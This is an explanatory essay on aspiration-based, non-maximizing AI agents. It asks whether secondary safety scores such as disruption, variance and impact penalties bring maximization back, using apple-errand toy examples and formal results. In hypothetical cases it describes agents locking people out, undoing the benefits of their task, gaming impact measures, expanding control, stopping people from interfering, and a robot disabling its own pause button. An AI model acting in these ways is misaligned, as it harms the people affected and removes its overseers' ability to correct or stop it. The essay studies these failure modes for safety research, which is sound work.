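# Do secondary safety criteria turn non-maximizing AI agents back into maximizers?

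## What is a non-maximizing agent, and why does it need a second criterion?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The textbook way to build one is to define an objective, a number that measures how well things are going, and have the agent search for the course of action that maximizes its expected value. A non-maximizing agent instead receives its goal as a constraint, such as a range into which some quantity should fall, and any plan that meets the constraint is good enough. Some AI safety researchers study these designs because they fear what a very capable system might do to maximize a badly chosen objective.

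If any plan that meets the constraint is acceptable, the agent needs a second criterion to choose one. Suppose a household asks its robot to bring home ten apples. The robot could walk to the market, take the bus, order a delivery or strip a neighbour's tree. A natural criterion is to prefer the plan that disturbs the world least. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) measures disruption as the number of modifications needed to turn the initial state into the goal state. Under this criterion, the robot picks the plan that yields ten apples with the fewest modifications.

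The robot no longer searches for the largest number of apples, but it now searches for the smallest disruption score. If the score is an imperfect measure of what the household would mind, the new search could go wrong in much the same way. Knowing why people want to avoid maximizing helps in judging how serious this problem is.

### The trouble with maximizing

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives as examples test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. When someone selects for a proxy, its link to the target can weaken or reverse, which is called a Goodhart effect. Schools with higher test scores may well teach better, but among schools that do everything they can to raise their scores, the scores may reveal little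 about the teaching.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled an agent with limited resources that maximizes an objective omitting some of the things its user values. Under their assumptions, the agent eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because the resources that maintain it could go to features in the objective instead.

Neth illustrates this with a small numerical example. Suppose the value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y, and limited resources restrict the agent to worlds where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best such world has about 3.32 of each, for a total value of 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is worse than a starting world with 3 of each, but slightly better than one with 2 of each. Neth is especially concerned about AI because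 developers train these systems with a great deal of optimization, and because a system used across the planet can do more harm with a bad proxy than one person can.

### Aspirations and feasibility

The main design under discussion comes from SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The design gives agents goals called aspirations, which are desired ranges for observable quantities. A climate-managing system, for example, would aim to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, whereas a conventional one would maximize some function of temperature and GDP.

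*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the formal version. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the world moves from its current state to a new one with probabilities given by the agent's world model. This repeats until the episode ends. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step changes some quantity, such as the household's stock of apples, and the total is the sum of these changes over the episode. Because the total depends partly on chance, the agent works with the expected total, which is the average over many imagined runs. This resembles the usual mathematics of reward, but without the assumption that more is better.

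An aspiration is a set of acceptable values for the expected total. It can cover several quantities at once, as in Dima and colleagues' example of buying ten oranges and/or apples for at most one euro per item. It can also have an upper limit, which distinguishes it from satisficing, where the agent accepts any option that passes a threshold. A satisficing robot that has to bring at least ten apples could buy every apple in town.

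Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end of the episode to compute the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy could achieve from each state. These two numbers bound the state's feasibility interval, and each available action has a feasibility interval of its own. Finding the upper bound is a maximization problem, but the agent uses the answer as a reference for its aspirations, not as a goal.

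If the aspiration lies inside the interval, a very crude way to make the expected total match it exactly is to toss a suitably weighted coin and then either maximize or minimize for the whole episode. If the quantity were global temperature, this method would lead to either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, so the SatisfIA team looked for a method that uses intermediate actions.

### The algorithm, with ten apples

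Suppose the market sells apples only in bags of twelve, and the robot may buy one bag or two. It can walk, take the bus, or stay at home. If it walks, it always arrives before closing time. If it takes the bus, it arrives in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise comes home with nothing. The feasibility interval is 12 to 24 apples for walking, 8 to 16 for the bus (two thirds of 12 and of 24), and exactly 0 for staying at home. The household wants an expected total of 10. The basic algorithm has four steps.

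1. The robot gives each action its own aspiration, the value in that action's feasibility interval closest to 10. The bus gets 10, walking gets 12 and staying at home gets 0.
2. It picks an under-achieving candidate, whose aspiration is at most 10, and an over-achieving candidate, whose aspiration is at least 10. Say it picks staying at home and walking.
3. It mixes the two so that the average comes out right. The probability of the over-achieving action is the distance from the lower aspiration to the target, divided by the distance between the two aspirations: (10 − 0)/(12 − 0) = 5/6.
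4. It draws an action with these probabilities, carries it out and passes the aspiration on to the new state. The new aspiration sits at the same relative height in the new state's interval as the old one did in the action's interval. An aspiration of 12 is at the very bottom of the interval for walking, so at the market the robot aims for the bottom again and buys one bag.

The robot returns with twelve apples five times in six and with none once in six, which averages ten. A slight drawback of step 4 is that once the robot has adjusted an aspiration to the end of an interval, it behaves from then on exactly like a minimizer or a maximizer.

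The bus already has an aspiration of 10, so the robot can take it without any mixing. Ten is a quarter of the way from 8 to 16, so a robot that reaches the market has an aspiration a quarter of the way from 12 to 24, which is 15. It meets that by buying two bags with probability 1/4 and one bag otherwise. A robot that misses closing time has an aspiration of 0, so the average is 2/3 × 15, which is again 10.

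Mixing and the rescaling in step 4 both preserve the expected total. One can therefore prove, working backwards from the last step of the episode, that the agent meets any feasible aspiration whichever two candidates it picks in step 2, as long as its world model has the probabilities right. For goals that involve several quantities, Dima and colleagues replace the intervals with simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives). The agent chooses one candidate freely from all its actions and others that pull in various directions to compensate, then gives the free candidate as much probability as the aspiration allows.

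### How much freedom is left

The guarantee covers the average and nothing else. Three policies for the apple errand all meet the aspiration, including the crude one that gambles between two bags and none:

| Policy | No apples | 12 apples | 24 apples | Expected total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home or walk, then buy one bag | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Take the bus, then buy one or two bags | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 10 | 68 |
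| Stay at home or walk, then buy two bags | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 10 | 140 |

There are infinitely many other acceptable policies. If the robot's behaviour at the market does not depend on how it got there, three numbers fully describe a policy: the probability w of walking, the probability b of taking the bus, and the probability m of buying a second bag on arrival. The expected total is 12 × (1 + m) × (w + 2b/3). Only w = 1 and m = 1 give the maximum of 24, so a maximizer has no choice. An aspiration of exactly 10 imposes one equation on the three numbers, which leaves a two-dimensional surface of acceptable policies. An aspiration interval from 9 to 11 leaves a three-dimensional region.

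More generally, if it takes d numbers to describe a policy, maximization typically singles out one policy or very few. An exact target usually leaves a set of policies of dimension d − 1, which is large but has no volume, and an interval leaves a set of full dimension d. The SatisfIA team prefers the interval for safety, because a policy that hits a target exactly has to be precise, and so in a sense special, while a little leeway makes no practical difference to most tasks.

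### Why the agent does not simply choose at random

A designer could have the agent draw one of the acceptable policies at random, with equal probability. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of some reference distribution of actions, rely on a related idea. Heitzig objects that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so drawing whole policies soon becomes intractable unless the agent can do it one step at a time. Heitzig's more important objection here is that the unsafe ways of meeting a goal may not be rare enough for a random draw to avoid them.

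If one acceptable plan in a hundred does serious harm, a robot that picks uniformly at random from the acceptable plans has about a 63% chance of doing serious harm at least once in a hundred errands. The true share of harmful plans is presumably much smaller for apples, but it could be much larger for ambitious goals, even those with an upper limit. For an agent that aspires to a few trillion paperclips and no more, many of the workable plans may involve stopping people from interfering. Heitzig accepts that aspirations do not solve this problem, and argues that a safe system would have to reject such tasks outright. On this view, aspirations may be necessary for safety, but they are not sufficient.

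There is some tension on this point within the project. Dima and colleagues, including Heitzig, also write that choosing randomly among adequate actions can be a useful safety measure by itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. The two positions are compatible if harmful plans are rare in most tasks and common in some. But the agent would need a way to tell which kind of task it has, which a uniform draw does not provide. This is the case for a secondary safety criterion, a rule separate from the task that gives each acceptable plan a safety score. A lower score means the plan is safer by that rule.

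### The main criteria

The criteria below are the main candidates. Most are deliberately generic, in the sense that they say nothing about apples or about human values.

- Disruption: the number of changes between the initial state and the goal state. A close relative, terminal state distance, is the expected distance between the state in which the episode ends and the one in which it began.
- Plan length: the number of actions in the plan or, where actions differ in cost, their total cost.
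- Variance: how widely the total scatters around its expected value. Dima and colleagues class this as a matter of performance, since it mostly concerns how well the agent serves its client.
- Extremity: how close an action's aspiration lies to either end of its feasibility interval.
- Disordering potential: how unpredictable the agent could make the future course of the world if it tried to, or if it broke down. The measure is the largest Shannon entropy, a standard gauge of uncertainty, that any policy could produce from that point on.
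- Deviation from a default policy: how far the agent's choices depart from a reference, such as a policy learned by watching people do similar tasks. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions.
- Power: how much control over the world the agent holds at each step, for instance how many different states it could reach.

Some of these criteria have a version that looks one step ahead and another that considers the rest of the episode but takes more compute. With variance, for example, the agent can prefer actions whose aspirations lie close to its current one, or it can calculate the variance of the final total, which requires knowing how it will act later.

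In the apple errand, the policy in the first row of the table has the lowest variance. Disordering potential or deviation from a default policy might well favour a different one, and Dima and colleagues suggest combining several criteria in a weighted sum. Whether the agent uses one criterion or a weighted sum, it gets a single number for each candidate. They advise against the obvious next step of choosing the candidate with the lowest number.

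## Is choosing the lowest-scoring acceptable action still maximization?

Choosing the lowest-scoring acceptable action is still maximization in the formal sense. An agent that carries out whichever acceptable plan has the lowest safety score solves a constrained optimization problem, and one can always rewrite such a problem as the maximization of a single objective. How much harm this does depends on how many plans the agent chooses among and how well the score tracks safety, and the aspiration itself may limit the harm.

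### Two criteria, one objective

Let g(π) be the safety score of a policy π, and suppose that no score exceeds some number M. Now define a new objective J:

- J(π) = −g(π) if π meets the aspiration
- J(π) = −(M + 1) if it does not

Every acceptable policy has a J of at least −M, which is higher than the J of any unacceptable one. A maximizer of J therefore picks the acceptable policy with the lowest g whenever an acceptable policy exists. An agent that first filters by the aspiration and then minimizes g ends up with exactly the same policies. If g is non-negative but has no upper limit, replacing it with g/(1 + g) preserves the order and keeps the score below 1.

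*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which concerns an AI system that must put permission ahead of its own values, treats this construction as an instance of the classical question of when a single number can represent a strict order of priorities. The penalty can be smaller than M + 1, as long as it pushes every forbidden option below the best permitted one.

Every behaviour maximizes some function, so the existence of J proves little by itself. The equivalence matters here because the agent actually searches for the plan with the highest J, and because J ranks the acceptable plans by a proxy. Among those plans, the agent maximizes the negative of its safety score rather than the number of apples, so by definition it is no longer a non-maximizing agent.

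### From many policies to one corner

An aspiration is meant to leave the agent a large set of acceptable policies. Strictly minimizing a score over that set usually rules out nearly all of them, and for a broad class of scores we can determine exactly which ones remain.

*A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) describes each policy by its expected number of visits to every pair of state and action at every step of the episode. In the apple errand, one of these numbers is the probability that the robot is at home and decides to walk. None of the numbers can be negative, and the robot must leave each state as often as it enters it. These rules are linear, so the possible lists of visits form a polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions. The expected number of apples is linear in the visits, and any safety score that adds up a fixed penalty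 for each action in each state is linear too. Finding the best acceptable policy is then a linear program, a standard type of problem whose solutions lie at corners.

Without an aspiration, the corners of the polytope are deterministic policies. Yang (2026) shows in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* that an outcome away from the corners can tie with the best corner under a linear objective but never beat it. An exact aspiration cuts the polytope and creates new corners, each on an edge between two old ones. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) reports a general result, which it credits to Feinberg and Rothblum, that a problem with W constraints has an optimal solution that randomizes once, at the start, over W + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in exactly one state. With a single target for apples, that solution needs at most two deterministic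 policies.

Take the ten-apple errand again, and suppose the safety score charges 1 point for the bus, 3 points for walking (the route crosses people's lawns) and 3 points for buying a second bag. The robot has five deterministic policies:

| Policy | Expected apples | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Bus, one bag | 8 | 1 |
| Walk, one bag | 12 | 3 |
| Bus, two bags | 16 | 3 |
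| Walk, two bags | 24 | 6 |

Among policies that average ten apples, the one with the lowest expected score, 1.5, always takes the bus and buys the second bag with probability 1/4. Staying at home or walking for one bag scores 2.5. Minimizing the score therefore reduces the two-dimensional surface of acceptable policies to a single policy, a mixture of two deterministic policies that differ only at the market.

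An ordinary maximizer could behave in the same way. Suppose its score were a quarter of a point per apple minus the safety penalties. Both bus policies would then score 1 and the other three would score 0. This agent would be indifferent between one bag and two, and the aspiration only determines how often it buys each. In effect, the constraint assigns each apple a value that can be weighed against the safety penalties.

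Corner solutions are also sensitive to small changes in the score. If the penalty for walking falls from 3 to 2.1, the robot's behavior doesn't change. At 1.9, the robot walks half the time, takes the bus the other half and never buys a second bag. This lowers its expected score only from 1.50 to 1.45. Few people would trust a disturbance score to that precision, but the argmin depends on the difference.

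Replacing the exact target with an interval from 9 to 11 does not help much. More apples raise the score, so the robot aims for exactly 9, buying a second bag one time in eight. The interval was supposed to remove the need for such precision. If the lowest-scoring policy overall lies inside the interval, the agent adopts it. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) has a matching result for long-run averages, where only binding constraints add deterministic policies to the mixture, so a single deterministic policy suffices when none bind.

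Not every score leads to a corner. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a default policy, taken over the whole episode, curves upwards in every direction, so it has a single lowest point, typically in the interior of the set. The agent is still left with one policy, but that policy randomizes in roughly the way the default does. Disordering potential, by contrast, gives each state and action a number that doesn't depend on the agent's own plans. If the agent adds these numbers up over the episode, the score is linear and leads to a corner again.

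### How hard does the agent select?

Whether a single policy is worrying depends partly on how many others the agent passed over. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring this in bits. The number of bits is how many times one must halve the set of all possible outcomes to get down to the share that is at least as good, by the agent's own ranking, as the outcome it achieved. Picking any plan from the better half takes one bit. Picking the lowest-scoring of 1,000 equally likely plans takes log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, and picking the lowest-scoring of a million takes about 20.

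The measure always needs a base distribution for comparison. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. The same plan can therefore count as heavily selected relative to a uniform distribution but hardly selected at all relative to how a person usually runs errands.

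A related measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's distribution over actions and the base distribution. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it for best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the best proxy score. For large n the divergence is about log n nats, or more exactly log n − (n − 1)/n (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For n = 1,000 the more exact formula gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. This is lower than log n, which is about 10 bits, because the best of 1,000 random draws falls in the top thousandth of the base distribution only about 63% of the time.

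*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can differ from the formula by an unbounded amount, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an upper bound. For example, if half of all draws are the same plan and that plan has the best score, a system that draws a thousand candidates will almost certainly choose it, but this amounts to only one bit of selection.

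In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically apply about 10 nats of optimization before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need an n of around 60,000 to apply that much, so the best of 1,000 is well short of it. But the proxy in that work was a model trained to predict human preferences about the outputs it was scoring. A generic safety score has had no such training, and nobody has shown that it would withstand as much optimization. An agent that plans several steps ahead also has far more than 1,000 plans to consider, as a small example from the SatisfIA team shows.

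### Fourteen apples in a week

An agent has seven days to end up with fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six, which gives thirteen possible actions, from −6 to +6. (The model lets the running total go below zero, as if the agent could eat from a store.) Of the roughly 62.7 million possible seven-day plans, 965,644 end with exactly fourteen apples. A rule that picks out one of these plans applies 19.9 bits of selection relative to a uniform draw from them. An obvious moderate plan is to harvest two apples a day.

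The SatisfIA team tried three toy scores on this task. Each is computed by looking one step ahead and ranges from 0 to 1. E(s) is the agent's current aspiration, and E(s,a) is the aspiration it would attach to action a. The relative height of a number in an interval is 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top.

- Squared deviation of aspiration, SDA = (E(s,a) − E(s))² / (width of the state's feasibility interval)². It is low if the action keeps the aspiration where it is, which tends to reduce the variance of the total.
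- Squared extremity of aspiration, SEA = 4 × (h − 1/2)², where h is the relative height of E(s,a) in the action's own feasibility interval. It is low if the aspiration sits near the middle of what remains possible.
- Squared extremity of Delta, SED = 4 × (k − 1/2)², where Delta is the change in one step and k is the relative height of the action's expected Delta between the smallest and the largest that any action offers. It is low if the action itself is middling.

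On the first day, SDA is zero for all thirteen actions, because fourteen apples remain feasible whatever the agent does. Later it is zero for any action that keeps the target within reach. An agent that minimizes SDA and breaks ties at random could therefore follow any of the 965,644 exact plans, so minimizing SDA does little more than rule out unnecessary gambles. The SatisfIA team nevertheless objected to it because, towards the end of an episode, only one action may have a score of zero. That leaves no room for other safety criteria. It also removes all randomness, and many members of the team believe randomness makes an agent safer.

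In this example, if the agent still needs e apples, harvests a today and has n days left after today, then SEA = ((e − a)/6n)², provided the target can still be reached, and SED = (a/6)².

On day one, when e is 14 and n is 6, an agent that minimizes SEA harvests six apples, because six is the closest available number to fourteen. Harvesting six gives a score of (8/36)², or 0.049, while harvesting none gives (14/36)², or 0.151. The rescaling step then sets the new aspiration to 8, which is what the agent still needs. On day two it harvests six again, for a score of (2/30)², or 0.004. On day three it harvests the last two apples it needs, for a score of zero, and then does nothing until day seven, the last day. Every action on that day has a feasibility interval of zero width, and *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* sets the relative height in that case to 1/2. All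 thirteen actions therefore have a SEA of zero, so the agent needs a tie-break, such as SDA, to be sure of doing nothing on day seven too.

An agent that minimizes SED does nothing for as long as it can still catch up, because harvesting nothing always has the lowest score. It does nothing on the first four days, since it could still harvest eighteen apples in the last three, which is enough. On day five, doing nothing would leave only twelve apples within reach. The best over-achieving candidate is to harvest two, which keeps the aspiration at exactly fourteen, and the mixing rule gives it a probability of 1. The agent then harvests six apples on each of the last two days to get the twelve it still needs.

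The first score was meant to keep the agent away from extremes, but under it the agent harvests the maximum for two days and then idles, while under the second it idles first and then harvests the maximum for two days.

The SatisfIA team then minimized the sum of SEA and SED and found that the agent still starts with six apples, because (14 − 6)² + 6² is 100, whereas five apples give 106. That calculation adds squared distances in apples, but the definitions divide the first distance by 36 apples and the second by 6, so SED carries 36 times the weight on day one. With the scores as defined, the agent minimizes (14 − a)² + 36a², which is 196 for no apples, 205 for one and 1,360 for six. It therefore starts with none and leaves most of the harvest to the end. The scaling determines whether the agent rushes or procrastinates, although nobody chose it for its effect on behaviour. The team does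 warn that a sum needs comparable scales and that someone would have to justify the factors.

### Short sight or strict minimization?

The team attributes the problem to the scores, which look only one step ahead and fail to anticipate later actions. If the general worry about secondary criteria is right, the cause is instead the minimizing. The example is small enough to test the team's explanation directly. We can keep each score and the strict minimization, but let the agent add up the score over the whole week and choose the exact plan with the lowest sum.

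| Score | Minimized day by day | Minimized over the whole week |
|---|---|---|
| SEA | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| SED | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| SEA + SED, as defined | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 |

(In the last row, the day-by-day rule has a tie on day six, so the final 4 and 5 could come in either order.)

The paper's claim is correct for SED. The sum of the squared daily harvests is smallest when all the harvests are equal, so with foresight, the agent that procrastinated most picks two apples a day instead. Strict minimization does no harm here because the weekly sum is a good measure of moderation.

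Planning further ahead does not change what an SEA-minimizing agent does. In this example, SEA is the square of the share of the agent's remaining capacity that it will still need after today. Finishing early lowers that share, and harvesting six apples on each of the first two days makes it as low as possible on every later day too. SEA therefore measures the agent's slack rather than its moderation.

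Minimizing a flawed score turns a mild preference into a guarantee. An agent that drew one of the 965,644 exact plans at random would harvest six apples on any given day about 15% of the time, and on both of the first two days about 1.7% of the time. An agent that minimizes SEA is certain to harvest six on both of those days. A random choice weighted by the score, called softmin, would fall somewhere between uniform random choice and minimization.

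The toy example supports only a narrow conclusion, that people who think hard about safety can write down a plausible score that favours exactly what they hoped to prevent, and that neither foresight nor a second score reliably corrects this. Six apples a day is extreme only in that it is the largest number available, and the team notes that it may or may not be unsafe. With thirteen actions to choose from each day and a single quantity, there is little room for hidden dangers.

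### Why the designers refuse to minimize

The SatisfIA team draws a similar lesson for more serious criteria. Even if designers combine every generic safety measure they can think of, they may well have forgotten something. The combined score would then be another misspecified objective, and strictly minimizing it would bring back the original problem. Dima and colleagues apply this reasoning to all of their safety criteria, including disordering potential and deviation from a default policy. They suggest that no criterion should completely determine the agent's actions, so they apply a softmin rule to the weighted sum instead of strictly minimizing it.

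The way in which designers combine the scores does not affect this argument. A weighted sum allows unlimited trade-offs, so that a very good value on one measure can make up for a terrible value on another. The team also considers a family of formulas borrowed from economics,

L = 1 − (Σ bᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the Lᵢ are the separate scores and the bᵢ their weights. With ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, L approaches the worst of the separate scores, and trade-offs disappear. Alternatively, the agent can filter: keep only the actions within the lowest tenth of the range on the first score, then filter again by the second, and so on. Limits on trade-offs do protect against one kind of mistake, since a good score on one measure can no longer hide a disaster on another. They cannot protect against a measure that is missing from the list altogether.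 For this reason the team keeps some randomness in the last step of the filter as well.

Heitzig has kept this position in later work, though with a rather different design. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give a robot an explicit objective, a carefully constructed measure of how many goals people can achieve. The robot favours actions that raise the measure, but a parameter limits how sharply it does so. Heitzig and Potham keep that parameter finite partly because the measure might miss "subtle but important aspects" of power, and full maximization could then drive those aspects to very undesirable states. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also has the system maximize its measure only "softly".

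Their own analysis gives some reason for the caution. Heitzig and Potham derive many welcome behaviours from the measure, such as asking for confirmation before an irreversible action. But they also find that a robot that believes it greatly empowers people might disable its own pause button, since people could achieve less without its help. Much more thought went into this measure than into SEA, and it still has a consequence that most people would want to rule out.

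### What the aspiration still limits

A reasonable reply to all of this is that the robot uses the safety score only to choose among plans that already meet the aspiration. A maximizer of apples is dangerous because more apples are always better, whereas the robot in the errand gains nothing by acquiring an orchard. Even if the score is badly designed, every plan the robot can choose brings home ten apples on average.

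This does protect against one kind of failure, in which the agent pushes the task quantity to an extreme. Many safety scores also have a natural floor. Disruption cannot fall below zero, which limits how much an agent can gain by reducing it, whereas the number of apples or paperclips has no such limit. The floor is less reassuring when outcomes are uncertain. If slightly more monitoring or control over the neighbourhood would lower expected disruption from 0.001 to 0.0001, an agent that strictly minimizes will do it, because the rule sets no threshold at which disruption is low enough.

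The reply also does little to prevent failures in quantities that the aspiration does not mention, because an aspiration can be strict about one quantity and still leave the agent nearly free to choose everything else. In the fourteen-apple week, requiring exactly fourteen apples rules out more than 98% of possible weeks, but that is only 6 of the 25.9 bits needed to pick out a single week. The remaining 19.9 bits are left for selection by the safety score.

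Neth's example, in which limited resources have to provide both happiness and beauty, shows how this could go wrong. Maximizing happiness alone led to a total value of 4.25. Now give the agent an aspiration instead, say a happiness between 3 and 3.5, and let a second criterion choose among the worlds that meet it:

| Second criterion | Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as few resources as possible | 3 | 0 | 3 |
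| Draw an acceptable world at random, all equally likely | about 3.2 on average | about 1.7 on average | about 4.9 on average |
| Stay as close as possible to a starting world with 3 of each | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Strictly minimizing resource use removes all the beauty, because beauty uses resources and appears in neither criterion. The result is worse than plain maximization of happiness. This is the mechanism Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described for omitted features, here occurring in the second stage. The aspiration still keeps happiness from falling below 3. The last row shows that strict minimization can also comfortably beat a random choice when the score happens to protect what matters, in this case because the starting world was already good.

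The reply therefore holds only to the extent that the aspiration is complete. Designers can strengthen it by moving known dangers out of the score and into the aspiration. Dima and colleagues show how to do this with probabilities: an aspiration can require that each desirable event happen with probability at least α and each undesirable event with probability at most β. The agent must then keep the chance of trampling a flowerbed, for example, at or below β, however much it would gain on other measures. This works for dangers that designers can name and the agent's world model can predict. A generic score is supposed to cover the rest, but for those dangers nobody can check beforehand whether the lowest-scoring plan is safe or merely strange.

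## What extreme plans result from minimizing disruption, plan length or variance?

One way to find out how a safety score can go wrong is to work out which plan minimizes it. For the toy scores in the apple harvest, this took a few lines of arithmetic. The more serious criteria are harder to handle, but a small household example is usually enough to show what strict minimization favours. The numbers in these examples are invented, and some of the plans are far beyond any household robot, because the examples are only meant to show which plan the formula ranks first.

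### Disruption: compared with what?

A disruption score is the distance d(s, b) between the state s that a plan leads to and a baseline state of the world b.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) gave an early formal version of this idea in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their AI maximizes U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, R penalizes impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. An agent with an aspiration could use R alone to choose among acceptable plans. R measures impact relative to a world in which attempts to switch the AI on had failed. To give that world a real probability, they imagine sending the switch-on signal through something like an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.

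An even simpler baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. Suppose the robot's trip to the market changes five things about the house, while the family at home changes another forty by cooking and playing. If the robot leaves them alone, the house ends up 45 changes away from where it started. If it locks them out first, the house ends up only six changes away, counting the lock, so a robot that strictly minimizes this score locks them out.

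An agent penalized for differences between the world and its starting state has a reason to prevent irreversible changes, even ones it wouldn't cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) calls this interference. In its example, an agent in a sushi restaurant has to reach a goal square and can take a dish off the conveyor belt on the way. A customer eating the dish would be an irreversible change, so the agent has a reason to remove the dish first, as agents did in some of the paper's simulations. A much more capable agent could go further, for instance by controlling the weather to keep it as it was.

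The usual fix is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a paper from late 2026, notes that such inaction baselines are common in research on side effects. The family's forty changes now happen in both worlds and cancel out, so the robot gains nothing by locking anyone out. However, the robot needs to model what would have happened without its actions, and the baseline creates a new loophole called offsetting.

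Krakovna and colleagues illustrate offsetting with a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt. Without the agent, the vase would break, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, which the agent can remove by putting the vase back on the belt. An aspiration can rule out this move by requiring that the vase be intact at the end, but it can't list everything that follows from success. Say a household asks its robot for ten apples because it plans to bake a pie for a neighbour. Without the robot, there would have been no pie. The robot can leave ten apples on the table, as the aspiration requires, and then cut the power to the oven to prevent this change. Similarly, an AI that has to cure a certain number of patients could bring the death rate back to its old level by other means.

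Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the problem to how designers specify tasks. Designers reward the state that signals completion, but most tasks are done for their consequences, and nobody can assign a reward to all of those. The consequences are then scored as side effects.

A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each step with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives a penalty for a change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline for that reason, and because it guarantees that inaction is never penalized.

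This baseline has its own drawbacks. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so the score doesn't count any damage that the crash would have caused anyway. The agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, for example. A similar problem arises if a second robot will fetch the apples whenever the first one fails to. Both robots then score about zero for trampling a flowerbed, because if either had done nothing, the other would have trampled one instead.

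Stepwise inaction also removes the agent's reason to undo some actions before they cause harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. To catch delayed effects like this, the agent has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing after each step. It is therefore penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't reduce the penalty.

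| Baseline | What a strict minimizer gains from | Cost of moving to the next baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Stopping other people from changing things | The agent must model a world without its own actions |
| No action since the start | Undoing the benefits of the task | The agent loses its reason to clean up after itself |
| No action at this step | Doing harm wherever idleness would also end badly | Someone must define a safe default for each kind of task |

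Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem because existing baselines allow either all of it or none. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a short period at a time and compares each plan with doing nothing over that period. The robot would then have a reason to close the door behind it, but little reason to reverse changes that people adapted to long ago. However, the comparison leaves out harm that appears only after the period ends.

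### Disruption: which changes matter?

Once a baseline is chosen, we still need a way to measure distance from it. Counting every physical difference doesn't work, because each action changes almost everything a little, and chaotic systems amplify those changes. A robot that walks to the market stirs the air, and some weeks later the weather is different than it would have been. If the score counts displaced air, every plan that involves leaving the house scores about the same, even one that steers a storm towards a town. An ordinary walk also eventually leaves all that air in a different place.

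Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that weighs its task against an impact penalty. If the weight on the penalty is high, the agent does nothing. If designers lower the weight until it acts, the penalty may fail to separate real damage from harmless disturbances. An agent with an aspiration, such as bringing home ten apples, is worse off in one respect, because it can't meet the aspiration by doing nothing. It has to pick one of the plans with near-maximal scores, and a strict minimizer will choose among them based on tiny differences.

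Armstrong and Levinstein respond by counting only changes that are predictable in advance. If an AI serves apricots to a capricious voter at breakfast and this happens to tip a very close election, the effect shouldn't count, however large, because nobody could have foreseen it. This seems right for the breakfast but wrong for a poison that kills a hundred people at random in a city of ten million. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only one in a hundred thousand, so the poison would barely change a score based on predictions about individuals. The score would also depend on how well the agent predicts, so the same plan could score differently after an upgrade.

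To turn predictions into a number, Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each possible combination of values is a cell, and the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max over cells of |P(cell | AI on) − P(cell | AI off)|

They hope that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of these facts. But an AI that strictly minimizes the maximum can easily get around it by spreading its changes over many cells. Suppose the world without the AI is equally likely to end up in any of 1,000 cells. An AI that moves it to 1,000 entirely different cells, again equally likely, has an R of 0.001. An AI that changes almost nothing, but raises the probability of one cell from 0.001 to 0.011, has an R of 0.01, ten times as high.

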